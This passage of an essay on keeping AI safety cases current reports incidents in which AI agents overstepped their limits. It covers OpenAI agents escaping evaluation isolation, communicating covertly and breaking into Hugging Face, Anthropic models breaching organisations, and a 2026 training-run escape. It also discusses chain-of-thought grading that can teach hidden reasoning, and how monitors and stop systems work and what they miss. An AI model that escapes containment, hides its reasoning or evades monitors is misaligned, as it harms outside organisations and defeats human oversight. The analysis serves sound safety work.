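| 100% | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 36% | 3.6 | 8 | 43% |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | 21% |

To estimate d, the retailer can plant invented failures in the records that its auditors and scripts search. If they find 20 out of 40, the best estimate of d is a half, which gives a threshold of 10. But the searchers may have been lucky, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 36%. A cautious retailer would therefore reopen the case at 8 observed failures, even though the claim allows 10. If d is really a half, an agent exactly at its limit will cause an unnecessary review in 13% of months, which takes some staff time. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would justify an even lower threshold.

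The last column shows that choosing the right threshold can't make up for poor detection. If the retailer notices only a fifth of failures, it will probably miss a doubled rate in any given month. It can pool data from several months, but then it learns of the problem later. If it notices half of all failures, a threshold of 23 over three months gives it a 92% chance of noticing a doubled rate, compared with 54% for a single month.

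A month without an alarm doesn't confirm that the failure rate is at most 10 per million. Even if the retailer detects every failure, one month's record supports that claim with 95% confidence only if it shows 4 failures or fewer. If it shows 5 to 15 failures, the safety case still depends on its older evidence.

Some failures should reopen the safety case regardless of the monthly total. The access control is supposed to make it impossible for the agent to show one customer another's account, so a single such disclosure contradicts that claim. Five failures caused by the same trick in one weekend are also a bad sign, because the Poisson calculation assumes that failures are independent.

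### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards switched off to measure its AI models' full capabilities. This was acceptable only if the models could not reach the outside world, an implied safety claim that was false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records several occasions when the company could have found this out.

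| Date in 2026 | Sign that isolation had failed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
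| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and investigated |

OpenAI therefore took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong, and nearly eight weeks from the first observation in May. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learnt that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

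The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders traced it to the right evaluation. They had an indicator but apparently no rule for responding to it. A maintained safety case would have stated that any communication between isolated agents contradicts the isolation claim, and that the run must stop until someone explains the communication.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warning signs that the company measured only after the incident. During one of the training runs for the main AI model involved, attempts to probe the limits of its environment and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent. The evaluation itself was another source of risk. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.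 OpenAI could have tracked how long agents kept working on tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable.

OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A record of good behaviour in ChatGPT would therefore have been poor evidence that these evaluations were safe.

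METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May and June, so the public account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from the company itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that account shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

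The number of incidents is in dispute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation yet. An indicator that counts "incidents" would need a definition precise enough for both sides to reach the same count.

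### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had carried out three break-ins. The implied claim was again that the test environment had no internet connection. In this case somebody had misconfigured the environment, so it was connected from the start.

The affected evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The false assumption therefore went uncorrected for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check it. Anthropic then found and published the problem within nine days.

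This assumption would have been easy to monitor. Before each evaluation, a small program inside the test environment could try to contact a harmless outside address that the company owns. The evaluation would start only if the attempt failed. This check would catch a connection that somebody left open, but it would not detect an AI model that finds a new way out.

### The training incident of 20 September

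By August OpenAI had rules that resembled the last three columns of the retailer's table. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The post also claims that OpenAI designed its new controls for isolation, so that one compromised component would not by itself give access to the internet.

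On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this was the second pause in three months and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

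The claim about isolation failed again about a month after OpenAI published it, although the company was still introducing the new controls in August. The claim about detection held up much better. OpenAI detected the problem in minutes instead of days, and it stopped far more work than in June, when staff let a single evaluation continue. One incident can't show how often the monitors catch an escape, and the 15 minutes don't include the time the configuration mistake had already gone unnoticed. Still, the incident is better evidence than a rehearsal because nobody staged it.

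### A false claim without an incident

Claims about process can fail without visible damage. OpenAI had a policy against directly grading an AI model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then be less useful.

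In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. In some training runs, the automated graders that determine rewards could read the reasoning. These runs contributed to several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and versions of Instant from GPT-5.1 onwards. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the error stayed hidden for about half a year after the first affected release. OpenAI found it with a new automated system that searched for such cases, without any user complaint or visible monitor failure.

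OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The safety case would still have to change. The original argument was that the models had no incentive to hide their reasoning, because training never rewarded or punished it. The new argument, that there was an incentive but tests found no sign of harm, depends on how well those tests detect hidden reasoning.

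Anthropic made the same kind of error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second independent case at the company. Redwood thinks this significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as evidence of its intentions. The repetition is also a reason to doubt other claims that something never happens in training, unless software checks them on every run. In a maintained safety case, the indicator would be the number of runs in which a grader can read the reasoning, with a threshold of one.

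### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Any safety case for a driverless taxi has to claim, at least implicitly, that the car will stop too. In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and in October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation.

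The strongest evidence came from the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras. By late November it had counted 19 violations since the school year began in August. Five were in November, after Waymo had changed the software to correct the problem. In December Waymo filed a recall report with the regulator. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles whose software, according to the official record, could let them pass a stopped school bus. As with the Cruise recall, the remedy was a software update, which Waymo had installed by 17 November. Austin reported another violation on 1 December, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

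Nobody reported an injured child, so these violations hardly affect Waymo's record of causing fewer injuries than human drivers. An indicator based on injuries would have missed the fault, which an outsider with cameras found within months. The five November violations also show why a repair needs its own threshold. Waymo had evidence that the first change was an improvement in development, but it needed to show that the cars now stopped for buses in Austin, which the district was testing with its cameras.

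### What OpenAI had changed by November

By November 2026, OpenAI had changed its training, monitoring and isolation. Some of these changes produce evidence that a safety case can use, while others only reduce the damage if the case is wrong.

| Change | How it limits harm | New evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet access | An AI model that escapes has less within reach | None by itself |
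| Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs | Ends output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop | Little beyond a record of the stops |
| Monitoring of frontier training runs and evaluations | Staff can intervene early | How often models attempt forbidden actions, as far as the monitors notice |
| Attacks on the containment by OpenAI's own strongest models | None until engineers repair what the attacks reveal | Which boundaries fail under a determined attack |
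| Training that rewards stopping when a task is broken | Fewer dangerous attempts, if it works | None until somebody tests the result |
| Access for four outside evaluators | None directly | Findings that don't depend on OpenAI's own judgement |

The attacks on the containment are the clearest source of new evidence because they can reveal defeaters of the isolation claim before an accident does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports findings on escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These closely match what went wrong in July. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because a later model may be better at the same attack, so OpenAI repeats the attacks continuously.

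Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. To interpret its counts, OpenAI needs to know what share of bad actions the monitors miss, just as the retailer needs to know d. When the company replayed the July incident, the expanded system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve some of its monitoring, so the result probably overstates how well the system works, as results on evaluations built from past incidents tend to do. The technical report also mentions automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work. Like the retailer's planted refunds, these could be used to estimate the share of bad actions the monitors miss.

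The outside evaluators could supply another. According to ITPro, METR will assess both alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. As of November, their reports were still to come.

Control Room's 35 seconds are the smallest part of the delay. In September, the human review started 18 minutes after the breach. The monitoring system can also trigger a stop without waiting for a person, which would save some of that time, but it has to detect the problem first. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests until it works again.

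Control Room's most useful feature for a safety case may be administrative. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which an AI model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that Control Room checks whether the job may continue each time it requests output. This requirement goes further than OpenAI's September guidelines, which described safety cases as something to work towards. It also makes an expiry date enforceable, because a company that withdraws a case can stop the jobs that depend on it. The retailer could do the same with a few lines of code in its payment system. Before each refund, the code would check that the safety case for the current version of the agent is still valid. If it isn't, the refund would wait for a member of staff.
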